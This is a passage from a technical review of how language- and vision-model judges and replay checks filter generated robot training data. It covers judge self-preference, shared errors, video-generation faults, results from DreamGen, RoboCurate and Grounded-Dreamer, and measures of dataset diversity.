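Not all model judges favour their own or their family's answers, and those that do sometimes favour them only slightly. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge raised the win rate of its own family by 3.8% and a Llama judge by 2.6%, while a Qwen judge lowered it by 2.8%. A builder therefore can't assume the size or direction of the bias for a new pair of models.

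For questions with a definite answer, mistakes that the judge and generator share probably matter more than the judge's stylistic preferences. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as the answer key for other models. Each judge overestimated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weak judge that filters a strong generator's data would therefore tend to discard correct answers to the hardest questions.

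### Judges from another family

A judge from another company helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the generator's. Measurements of how much models' mistakes overlap vary widely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

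Other results are more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models over repeated runs on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a paired run was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair of models and 2.1% for another.

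The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The 87% covers only cases where the models were wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers to choose from. The 9.6% comes from free-text answers and includes questions that the second model got right. It may also understate how many errors a filter would miss, because a judge can accept a wrong answer that it would not have produced itself. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

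*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

### How far errors coincide on physical questions

Each question in *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has four pictures of a room from different positions, and the model has to find the one in which something in the room has changed. Guessing would give 25%. People scored 83.3%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%, and five other models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between 14.3% and 24.2%. When the change was a rotated object, all six models scored below 10%, compared with 76% for people.

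The models scored below chance, so something drew them towards wrong pictures. Cao and colleagues had included unchanged views that look different, for example because a basketball is out of the frame, and in an early trial the models' errors were concentrated on these. If one of these models had generated the answers, a judge from another company would often have accepted the same wrong picture. The team used feedback from models while designing the questions, so models probably share fewer errors on ordinary data.

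3DCueBench shows the same problem with a known cause. In half of its questions about distances between objects, the object that looks closer in the flat picture is really farther away. GPT-5.5 scored 35.7% on these questions, and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored 37.0%. Each question has only two options, so both models must have given the same wrong answer to at least 27% of them.

Some other shared errors resemble common-sense assumptions. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that models often rely on an object's usual size instead of what the picture shows, and that such errors recur across architectures and prompts. Such a model might mistake a toy pitcher near the camera for a full-size one farther back, and the model judging its answer might make the same mistake. In *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025), models answering true-or-false questions about stacked objects chose "false" more often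 as the stacks got taller.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 87.8% on multiple-choice questions about distance and 47.7% on questions requiring a numerical answer, according to *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026). A judge like this could be useful for checking "The glass is nearer than the pitcher" but not "The glass is 50 centimetres from the pitcher".

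### Where model judges do well

There is still a serious case for model judges, because a judge can apply the same written instructions to a million examples, which no team of annotators can do, and on some tasks it agrees with people or programs almost perfectly. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a judge that was given the correct answer agreed with a rule-based program on 99.31% of about 70,000 mathematics answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a judge, also given the correct answer, agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one right answer and 99.3% for questions with several. In both studies, the judge only had to compare an answer with the correct one. A robot builder can use a judge the same way, to compare a generated sentence with a measured distance.

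Even without an answer key, a mediocre judge can improve a dataset, at least where the evidence is all in the text. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had a model score whether generated course reviews really expressed the opinions in their labels. On reviews that people had labelled, the model agreed only moderately with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.56. Filtering by its scores still reduced the trained models' errors on one of two sets of real student comments, and training on the lowest-scoring reviews ruined performance on both.

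Marsili and Gkioxari tested model judges on spatial reasoning, which is closer to robotics. They marked 100 of their model's plans and programs by hand, checking, for example, whether a plan dealt with every spatial relation in the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same reward in 87% of cases and was usually too strict when it differed. Qwen3-8B matched in 15% and Llama 3.2 11B in 7%, so a small open model may be useless for a job that a larger one does well. However, the judges read only text and did not have to check it against the scene.

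### AutoVDC: judges that look at the picture

*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that have to look at the image. The researchers took driving photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object, and added errors to about 30% of the boxes. An object detector first flagged every box that differed from its own prediction. A vision-language model then examined the flagged part of the photograph, with the box drawn on it, and decided whether the box contained the named object and fitted it well. The table gives each judge's recall, the share of flagged errors it caught.

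| Judge | Misplaced box | Wrong label | Missing box | Extra box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Llama, trained for the task | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Without special training, the two strongest judges caught nearly all the wrong labels but missed more than a third of the misplaced boxes. Llama missed 86% of the misplaced boxes. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably do better, although results from Cao and colleagues suggest that they are still weak at judging position.

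Vasa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples with added errors and a written reason for each verdict, which raised its recall on misplaced boxes from 0.14 to 0.90. In a test set with 758 added errors, the original Llama removed 344 of them along with 41 good boxes, and the fine-tuned one removed 696 along with 46 good boxes. If those 758 errors were 30% of all the boxes, about 19% of the boxes left after filtering would be wrong with the original Llama and about 3.5% with the fine-tuned one.

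The judge was trained on the same four kinds of error used in the test, which helps explain its high recall. But it also found 39 real mistakes in the original dataset, so it had learned to detect more than the artificial errors. It did less well on a larger and more varied dataset, where the detector had itself been trained on faulty boxes. The whole system caught 77% of the errors in that dataset, and 22% of the boxes it flagged as wrong were correct.

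All the added errors were random. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset repeats the same mistake consistently, the detector may learn it as correct and never flag it for the judge. Repeated mistakes are the kind of error that generated data are most likely to contain. The good boxes that the judge removed were often unusual or ambiguous cases, so filtering can also make a dataset narrower.

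### Qualities that filters seldom check

Most filters test whether an answer is acceptable and leave other properties of the data unexamined. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present LLM Data Auditor, a framework that sorts the available measures for six types of generated data. They conclude that most researchers judge generated data by whether it improves the model trained on it, and seldom examine the data directly.

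The overview lists these measures for the data types that matter most to robot builders. "Agent data" includes tasks, plans and control data for robots.

| Quality | Text | Reasoning | Images and video with text | Agent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, such as whether a plan runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
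| Leakage of test questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Record of origin | No | No | Yes | No |

A "no" in the survey suggests that a builder of robot data will find few established measures of whether an explanation follows from the picture. The survey covers only representative work, though, so someone may have measured the quality elsewhere. Such measures matter because a filter that checks only the final answer will keep a bad explanation whenever the answer is correct. Cao and colleagues had people review the explanation behind every correct answer in *Same Space or Not*, and 404 of the 1,368 explanations (29.5%) didn't give valid support for the answer.

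### Choosing a second judge

How much a second judge helps depends on which errors it shares. In the earlier case, there were 20 errors in every 100 examples, and 5 of them were mistaken beliefs that the first judge shares. Suppose a second judge has the same rejection rates, the two judges otherwise make their mistakes independently, and the builder keeps only what both accept.

| Filter | Wrong examples kept | Right examples kept | Residual error rate |
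|---|---|---|---|
| First judge only | 9.0 | 72.0 | 11.1% |
| Second judge shares the same beliefs | 5.4 | 64.8 | 7.7% |
| Second judge shares none of them | 2.7 | 64.8 | 4.0% |

Both second judges reject the same number of good examples, but the independent one removes far more errors. Koyama and colleagues reduced the preference for particular models by combining the scores of several judges, but combining judges can't remove a mistake that they all make. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

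Before choosing a judge, a builder can measure how often it accepts the generator's errors. Suppose people have checked 300 random examples and found 60 wrong. The builder gives all 300 to a candidate judge without the human verdicts, and the judge accepts 27 of the 60 wrong examples and 216 of the 240 right ones. The estimated error rate among accepted examples is 27 out of 243, or 11.1%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%. The 27 accepted errors are worth reading because they show which mistakes the judge shares with the generator. For exact distances and weights, the reference answers should again be real measurements.

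## Checking generated robot videos and the actions inferred from them

A generated robot video and the actions inferred from it can each be wrong, so a builder has to check the video, the actions and whether the two match.

### How DreamGen makes a training example

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DREAMGEN*, describe a pipeline that later researchers often extend or use as a baseline. It has four steps.

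1. **Adapt a video model to the robot.** The team usually started from WAN2.1, a general video model, and trained it further on recordings of people steering the robot. They trained only a small set of added weights, so that the model would keep what it had learned from internet video.
2. **Generate videos.** From a photograph of the scene and a written instruction, the video model generates what happens next.
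3. **Infer the actions.** The inverse dynamics model predicts the actions between two frames, then moves forward one frame and repeats. It receives no instruction and no joint readings, so it has to rely on the visible movement.
4. **Train the policy.** The policy learns to predict the inferred actions from the images and the instruction. It normally also receives the robot's joint positions, but a generated video has none, so the team fills in zeros.

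By default, the inverse dynamics model learns from the same recordings as the video model, so the two may share gaps. In the experiments on new behaviours, those recordings were of 2,884 pick-and-place movements by a Fourier GR1 humanoid robot, so neither model was trained on examples of this robot pouring. If the wrist never turns past 60 degrees in the recordings, the video model has to extrapolate what a steeper tilt looks like, and the inverse dynamics model has to extrapolate which command produces it. The inverse dynamics model is therefore a poor check on the video model in situations that the recordings lack.

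### What DreamGen's results show

For each of 14 new behaviours, the team generated 50 videos and trained a policy, NVIDIA's GR00T N1, on those videos alone. Average success on the real robot was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for the same policy trained only on the pick-and-place recordings. On 13 tasks in new environments, where the team had collected only starting photographs, success rose from 0% to 28.5%.

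The baseline had seen no examples of the new behaviours, so these results show that generated videos are much better than no examples, but not how many real recordings they could replace.

The scores also include partial credit. For pouring water, the baseline scored 40% and the policy trained on generated videos scored 55%, but picking up the bottle earned half a point. With ten trials, 55% could mean that the robot poured successfully five times, or that it picked up the bottle every time and poured only once.

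A test in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, does compare generated data with real demonstrations. ("Real" here means that a person controlled the simulated robot.)

| Real demonstrations per task | Real only | Real plus 240,000 generated trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.6% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

A policy trained only on the 240,000 generated trajectories did slightly better than one trained on 720 real demonstrations. But the video model that generated those trajectories had itself learned from 1,200 human demonstrations. Results also varied widely between tasks. The policy trained only on generated data averaged 42% on the three button-pressing tasks and 4.5% on the eight pick-and-place tasks, while training on 300 real demonstrations per task gave 78% and 23%. In relative terms, generated data fell furthest behind on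 tasks where the robot had to grasp and carry something.

Generating the trajectories took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per trajectory, whereas the simulated grasps in *HuG* took about four seconds each.

### Faults to look for

The examples in this table are invented, but each fault is one that researchers have described in generated robot videos or their inferred actions.

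| Fault | Example in a generated pour | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Object appears or vanishes | A second glass appears halfway through | Track every object from frame to frame |
| Object drifts or jumps | The glass slides towards the pitcher by itself | Look for movement that nothing in the scene caused |
| Contact without touch | The gripper covers the handle in the picture but is 5 cm in front of it | Use a second camera view, or replay the actions with a 3D model of the pitcher |
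| Impossible joint position | The elbow bends the wrong way | Compare the arm with the real robot's shape and joint limits |
| Wrong task done convincingly | The robot neatly moves the glass and never pours | Compare each step with the instruction |
| Actions that don't match the video | The wrist turns 60 degrees in the video but 40 in the commands | Replay the commands and compare the movement |

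*Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* describes several of these faults in tests of 25 video models. Robot arms floated, missed objects, skipped steps or finished tasks in physically impossible ways, sometimes in videos that looked polished.

A false success is harder to spot. *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model generating a successful grasp from actions that failed on the real robot. Such a video can look right throughout, so checking it requires running the actions on a robot or in a sufficiently accurate simulator.

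### Choosing a video model and filtering its videos

DreamGen Bench, which Jang and colleagues published with their pipeline, compares four video models, each with and without adaptation to the robot. The models generate videos from 48 simulated kitchen scenes and 127 humanoid scenes with new objects, behaviours or environments. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model, each judge whether the robot carried out the instruction. The physics score is supposed to be the average of scores from Qwen2.5-VL and VideoCon-Physics, a model trained on people's ratings of generated videos.

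The team reports correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 between GPT-4o's instruction scores and people's. Recalculating them from the printed scores gives 0.85 to 0.97. These correlations are still high, but each is based on only four models.

An automated judge can rank video models well but still be bad at filtering individual videos. In the simulated kitchens, Qwen2.5-VL passed between 8% and 29% of each adapted model's videos, while people passed between 79% and 94%. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92 because it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. But using it to filter individual videos would have discarded more than two thirds of the good ones.

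Jang and colleagues trained policies on 7,000 generated trajectories from each model to test whether the benchmark predicts policy success. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to produce better policies in RoboCasa. But most of the unadapted models scored close to zero, so the trend may mainly reflect the difference between adapted and unadapted models. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can be used to choose between two good models.

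For all four adapted models on all four test sets, the published physics score equals the average of two instruction-following scores, one from Qwen2.5-VL and one from people. Either the columns are mislabeled or physics was not measured separately. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about whether videos follow instructions than about whether they obey physics.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 video world models and found that high visual quality did not necessarily make a model useful for robot tasks. One of its tests trains a policy on each model's generated trajectories. *BWM* (2026) reports results from this test with 25 trajectories for each of two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. Average success ranged from 14% to 94.5% depending on the video model, compared with 71.5% for a policy trained on real data. This wide range shows how much the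 choice of generator matters. However, the 94.5% came from the model that *BWM* introduces, and two tasks are too few to show that its videos are generally better than real recordings.

### What WFM-Eval adds

Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WFM-Eval*, tested judges on individual videos. People labelled 468 clips from six robot datasets as showing a completed task or not, and vision-language models judged the same clips. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, was right 74.4% of the time and had an F1 score of 69.5%. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted videos that really show success, with recall, the share of successful videos that the judge accepts:

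F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some judges accepted too many videos, while Qwen2.5-VL rejected too many, as it did in DreamGen's simulated kitchens. Combining the judges did not solve the problem.

The team also built a check that doesn't ask a model for an overall verdict. An object detector, Molmo-7B, finds each object in each frame of the generated video and of a real recording of the same task. A program then looks for four kinds of event: an object that appears, vanishes, drifts away from its position in the real recording or jumps. To reduce false alarms, the program requires an object to be detected in three of five neighbouring frames. The severity score is

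S = min(1, Σw / MK)

M is the number of frames, K is the number of objects, and w is the weight of each event: 10 for an object that appears, 8 for one that vanishes, 5 for a jump and 3 for drift. Lower scores are better.

| Video model | GR1 humanoid | AgiBot two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict2 | 0.396 (1st) | 0.699 (5th) |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.436 (2nd) | 0.630 (2nd) |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.482 (3rd) | 0.596 (1st) |
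| Cosmos Predict2.5 | 0.501 (4th) | 0.682 (4th) |
| Wan2.2 | 0.518 (5th) | 0.661 (3rd) |

The best model for the humanoid was the worst for the two-armed robot, so a builder should compare models on the robot and scenes the data are for. Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. On the humanoid, Predict2.5 had a cluster of videos with the worst possible score, but Predict2 did not.

This check needs a real recording for comparison, but there usually isn't one for new behaviours, where generated videos are most useful. It might also count a correct pour as drift if the pour follows a different path from the recorded one. And because the check relies on one detector, Molmo-7B, it could count a transparent glass as vanished if the detector overlooks it.

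The paper reports that Predict2, which had the better humanoid score, also led to better policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with an average success rate of 95.45% compared with 86.70% for Predict2.5. According to the project page, Khose and colleagues attached an action output to each video model and trained the model itself as a policy, rather than training policies on generated videos. The result therefore suggests that Predict2 was a better starting point for a policy. The paper connects the difference to invented objects misleading a policy during training, but the result provides little evidence about whether videos with fewer faults make better training data. The comparison also covers only two models, and more than half of the total difference comes from one of the four groups of tasks.

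### Actions that don't match the video

A judge model given only the video can't detect a wrong motor command. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 400 generated samples by hand and found 27 with good video but wrong inferred actions. A vision-language judge using DreamGen Bench's prompt rejected 1 of the 27. *RoboCurate*'s own filter rejected 19, or 70.4%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 84%.

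Their filter replays the inferred actions on a simulated robot and records a video. A small classifier then compares the movement in that video with the movement in the generated one. The team trained the classifier on real recordings instead of generated videos, because the generated videos' action labels might have been wrong. They paired each recording with a simulated replay of its true actions, and made mismatched examples by pairing a recording with a replay from a different moment or episode.

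They then tested the filters on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. A policy pretrained on real and unfiltered generated data, then trained on 300 demonstrations per task, succeeded 22.7% of the time. Two filters that checked only whether the video looked physically plausible raised this to 22.8% and 23.0%. The team's own video judge raised it to 24.2%, and adding the replay check raised it to 29.3%. Without generated data, the policy succeeded 15.4% of the time.

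Only 27 of 400 samples had a good video with wrong actions, so the replay check probably helped so much because it also removed many bad videos, since a simulated robot can't reproduce an impossible movement. This explanation would fit with DreamGen, where Jang and colleagues replayed inferred actions and concluded that most of the problems came from the videos.

In tests on a real humanoid called ALLEX, the team used the classifier to choose the best of four generated videos. For pouring from a can, a behaviour with no real demonstrations, the success rate was 25.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DreamGen-style data and 0% for real data from another task. The method required more video generation, since it kept only one of every four videos.

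The classifier checks only whether the robot moves the same way in both videos. If the gripper closes 5 centimetres in front of the pitcher in both, the movements match and the sample passes.

*EVA* (2026) describes a cheaper check that needs no simulator. It calculates how smoothly the inferred actions move the joints and whether they exceed the robot's limits. If q is a joint angle and Δt is the time between commands, the joint's speed is

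v = (q₂ − q₁) / Δt

Suppose the inferred wrist angles are 10, 14 and 34 degrees, a tenth of a second apart. The wrist's speed then jumps from 40 to 200 degrees per second, which suggests a fault in the video or in the inferred actions. But smooth actions don't prove that the video is sound, because an inverse dynamics model trained only on data from a real robot may infer ordinary joint angles even when the arm in the video bends impossibly.

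It can also be hard to tell which model made the error. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026), a study of world models for navigation, used an inverse dynamics model to estimate a robot's path from video. The estimate's forward-motion error was 0.35 metres larger on generated frames than on real ones. The world model may have generated the wrong motion, or the inverse dynamics model may have estimated the motion poorly because the images were unfamiliar. The inverse dynamics model had also failed an accuracy check that the researchers set in advance, so they treated the result as exploratory.

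A second source of information about the movement can help correct the inferred actions. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes turning videos of people into videos of robots. The inverse dynamics model was less accurate about wrist positions than a reconstruction of the human hand, so the method used the reconstruction to correct the wrist and kept the model's predictions for the fingers.

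### Grounded-Dreamer: replaying the whole task

To find out whether the gripper reached the pitcher, the simulator needs a pitcher in the right place. *Grounded-Dreamer*, from October 2026, provides one by rebuilding the scene from photographs. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, describe the process:

1. Software reconstructs the objects in 3D from a few photographs and matches the simulated camera to the real one.
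2. An agent based on a language model writes programs that carry out the task in the simulator. These produce 100 to 150 trajectories per task.
3. The team uses the trajectories to adapt a video model and an inverse dynamics model. They hide everything except the arm and the objects it handles, so that the models concentrate on the movement.
4. An image model creates realistic starting pictures with the objects in new, known positions.
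5. The video model generates a video from each picture, and the inverse dynamics model infers the actions.
6. The simulator replays the actions with the objects in those positions. The team keeps the trajectory only if the task succeeds.

In one case the video showed success, but the replay failed because the gripper was in the wrong place. Contact that looks right in a flat picture can be wrong in depth. A replay with 3D objects can reveal this, as well as movements that the robot's joints don't allow.

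The team tested two policies on a real robot arm: Diffusion Policy and π0.5, a larger pretrained policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The figures below are averages over seven tasks, with 20 trials per task.

| Training data per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 4% | 9% |
| 5 real demonstrations | 9% | 14% |
| 50 generated trajectories that passed replay | 43% | 55% |
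| 5 real and 50 generated | 53% | 66% |
| 50 real demonstrations | 54% | 64% |

Training on generated data alone gave results fairly close to training on 50 real demonstrations, and adding five real demonstrations closed the gap. The differences between the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. Simulation alone scored low, even though the video model had learned its movements from the same simulator, which suggests that realistic images account for much of the gain. Training a policy on the original simulated movements, with realistic images replacing the simulated ones, would show how much the newly generated movements add.

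The generated data had a larger advantage in unfamiliar conditions. The team varied the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in the starting pictures, then tested the policies in new conditions. Diffusion Policy had an average success rate of 4% when trained on real demonstrations and 36% when trained on generated data. For π0.5, the rates were 16% and 49%. (The paper's text gives 7.1% rather than 4%, but its seven task scores average 4.3%.) The real demonstrations had much less visual variety, so this comparison tests variety as much as the source of the data. Applying similar edits to the real recordings would make it fairer.

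Jiang and colleagues also mixed in trajectories that had failed the replay check:

| Share of trajectories that passed replay | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 55% |
| 80% | 33% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% | 24% |

Replacing a fifth of the good trajectories with failed ones lowered success by 10 and 13 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from having fewer good trajectories. Adding failed trajectories while keeping all the good ones would have separated this effect from the harm done by the failed ones.

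The replay check is only as accurate as the simulator, where both models also learned the task. If the simulated handle has too much friction, the models may learn a loose grip that passes the replay but would make the real robot drop the pitcher.

### When more generated video stopped helping

In the RoboCasa experiment, the success rate kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of generated trajectories. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so each additional trajectory helped less than the one before.

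In other studies, success levelled off much earlier. With 50 real demonstrations, the policy in *RoboDream* succeeded 36.3% of the time. Adding 100 generated demonstrations raised this to 62.5%, but the gains levelled off at about 200. The paper suggests that the recorded movements it reused were too similar, or that the generated images still differed too much from the real scene. In two drawer tasks, Jiang and colleagues saw success level off at about 150 generated trajectories, even though all of them had passed the replay check, which can remove bad trajectories but can't add movements that the generator never produces.

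The benefit of generated data also depends on the number of real demonstrations. On the rearrangement tasks in RoboCurate's simulated tests, DreamGen-style data raised success from 16.1% to 21.1% when the policy had 300 demonstrations per task. With 1,000 demonstrations, success was 30.9% without the generated data and 30.7% with them. The replay filter also helped less with more demonstrations, raising average success across all 24 tasks from 34.0% to 34.6%.

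In some tests, policies trained with generated data did worse. When Jang and colleagues added generated videos to a small set of real hammering demonstrations, Diffusion Policy's score fell from 35% to 15%, while GR00T N1's rose from 60% to 65%. With ten trials each, either change could be due to chance.

*DexTouch-WM* (2026) provides a broader test. Its world model predicts both video and the readings of touch sensors on a robot's hand. The researchers trained three policies on 200 real trajectories for each of four tasks. They then replaced 100 of these with generated versions that kept the recorded actions but used predicted video and touch readings. They tested two versions of the world model, one adapted to the tasks using only robot recordings and the other using a mix of robot and human recordings. The scores are averages on the real robot, where 1 means it completed the task every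 time.

| Policy | 200 real | Half generated, robot-only world model | Half generated, mixed world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

Five of the six averages fell. With data from the mixed world model, X-VLA's score for standing a bottle upright dropped from 0.6 to zero, although the two world models had given similar scores when used to evaluate policies. Errors in inferred actions can't explain the losses, because the actions were real. Errors in the generated images or touch readings may have hurt the policies, or the policies may have needed more than 100 real trajectories. Comparing these policies with ones trained on only the remaining 100 real trajectories would show whether the generated half did harm or just helped less than the recordings it replaced.

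## Measuring how narrow the data are

The builder also has to measure what the data cover, because filtering out bad pours doesn't add objects missing from the generated data, such as opaque mugs.

### How a million examples can cover little

The simplest cause of narrow data is sending the same prompt many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 language models, repeating each request 50 times per model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so using a second model may add less variety than a builder expects.

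The 0.8 threshold makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas exceed it because both answers respond to the same prompt. Some of the effect remained after they allowed for this. D K and Hatzel (2026), using both human judges and automatic measures, found in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that stories by language models resemble one another more than stories by people do. Making the models' word choice more random, or telling them what to avoid, made little difference.

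Generators also tend to produce typical cases. *RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 robot tasks from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and human designers. GPT-4o set nearly 90% of its tasks in homes, kitchens and offices, although the list of settings also included factories, shops and hospitals. Its tasks covered 25.4% of the 118 listed skills, and Gemini's covered 24.6%. The human designers' tasks covered only 17.7% and were dominated by picking and placing, so generated data are not always narrower than human-written data.

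Fixed templates also make data narrow. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) examined instructions in common robot datasets, most of which came from people or scripts. RT-1, a large kitchen dataset, has 3.7 million instruction sentences, but only 577 of them are distinct, and they use just 49 different words. In all the datasets studied, fewer than 1% of commands contained a negation, as in "give me the apple that is not rotten". A generator that starts from such data can reproduce its narrowness. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also cites evidence that rigid output formats reduce the variety of what a language model writes.

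Finally, filters remove unusual examples along with bad ones. MimicGen, a system that adapts recorded demonstrations to new object positions, turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by keeping only successful runs. *Physical AI* points out that this favours behaviours that were already feasible. Suppose 5% of generated pours use an opaque mug, and a judge that needs to see the water accepts 30% of these and 90% of the others. The share of opaque mugs falls to

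(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 1.7%

A builder who keeps the rejected examples can find this by comparing acceptance rates for different kinds of object.

Filters for damaged recordings have a similar effect. *Physical Words* (2026) sets initial limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of each measured quantity, such as a recording's length, and then adjusts them by hand. Without the adjustment, filtering on five unrelated quantities would flag about 10% of the recordings. Some of these would be faulty, but others might show a robot jerking its arm to catch a tipping glass.

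### Different words or different events

A dataset can vary a lot in one respect and hardly at all in another.

| What varies | Example in pouring data |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Pour the water", "Fill the glass" |
| Appearance | Lighting, colour of the counter |
| Objects | Clear glass, opaque mug, heavy steel jug |
| Actions | Angle and speed of the tilt, place of the grip |
| Contacts | Spout touches the rim, wet handle slips in the gripper |
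| Failures and recoveries | Glass tips and the robot steadies it |

Wording and appearance are the easiest features to vary. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026), a vision-language model rewrites "pick up the blue coffee mug" as, for example, "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". This may make a policy less sensitive to phrasing, but the recorded movement stays the same. The *RoboCurate* pipeline from Kim and colleagues also preserves the motion while changing the images, by altering the table, the object's appearance, the lighting or the background. Combining 100 recorded movements with 20 wordings and 50 backgrounds gives 100,000 examples but still only 100 movements.

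Tambwekar, DeCastro and colleagues (2026), in *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-Set Embodied Assistance*, show how data can vary in wording and still have a gap. They trained two models to coach players of Overcooked, a cooking game, using simulated players with 16 kinds of mistake or none. GPT-4o wrote the coaching comments and rephrased them in different styles, such as urgent or encouraging, but the simulated players always followed a single recipe. On two new recipes, the larger model gave correct coaching 0% of the time, which rose to 86% after training on a few examples. GPT-4o also judged the coaching, so the exact figures may be off, but the jump suggests that a small amount of data can largely fill a known gap. The same model's suggestions for the player's next move were already correct 55.0% of the time before it trained on those examples, and 56.7% after.

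### Counting near-duplicates

To find the near-duplicate rate, the builder groups examples that are almost the same. If n examples form g groups, the rate is

1 − g/n

*Physical Words* compares recordings of the same task in the same scene and counts two as near-duplicates if the wrist positions differ by less than 2 centimetres at corresponding key moments. If 10,000 recordings of pouring form 400 groups of near-duplicates, the near-duplicate rate is 96%, counting all but one recording in each group.

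The result depends heavily on the rule used to identify duplicates. Under this rule, two pours with the same wrist path count as duplicates even if the water goes into the glass in one and onto the counter in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, with embeddings, a threshold of 0.8 would merge many answers with different ideas. A builder can choose a better threshold by having people label a few hundred pairs as same or different.

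A low duplicate rate doesn't prove variety either, because fifty unique sentences can all describe the same pouring action. Wanna and colleagues report that 99.8% of the sentences in Alpaca, a model-written instruction dataset, are unique, but that figure doesn't measure how many different actions the sentences describe.

### The effective number of categories

Even without duplicates, one kind of task may dominate the data. The effective number of categories takes this into account. If pᵢ is the share of examples in category i, it is

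N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which measures how evenly the examples are spread across tasks. If ten tasks each have 10% of the examples, the entropy is ln 10 and N is 10. If one task has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the entropy is 0.50 and N is about 1.6, so the dataset is less varied than one split evenly between two tasks.

N depends on how the builder defines the categories. Splitting "pour from a pitcher" into "pour from a glass pitcher" and "pour from a plastic pitcher" raises N without adding any recordings. Categories with no examples add nothing to the sum, so N can't show which categories are missing.

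For robot movements there may be no obvious categories. The Vendi score works from similarities instead. Let K be a table of similarities between every pair of n recordings, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of K/n. These add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares:

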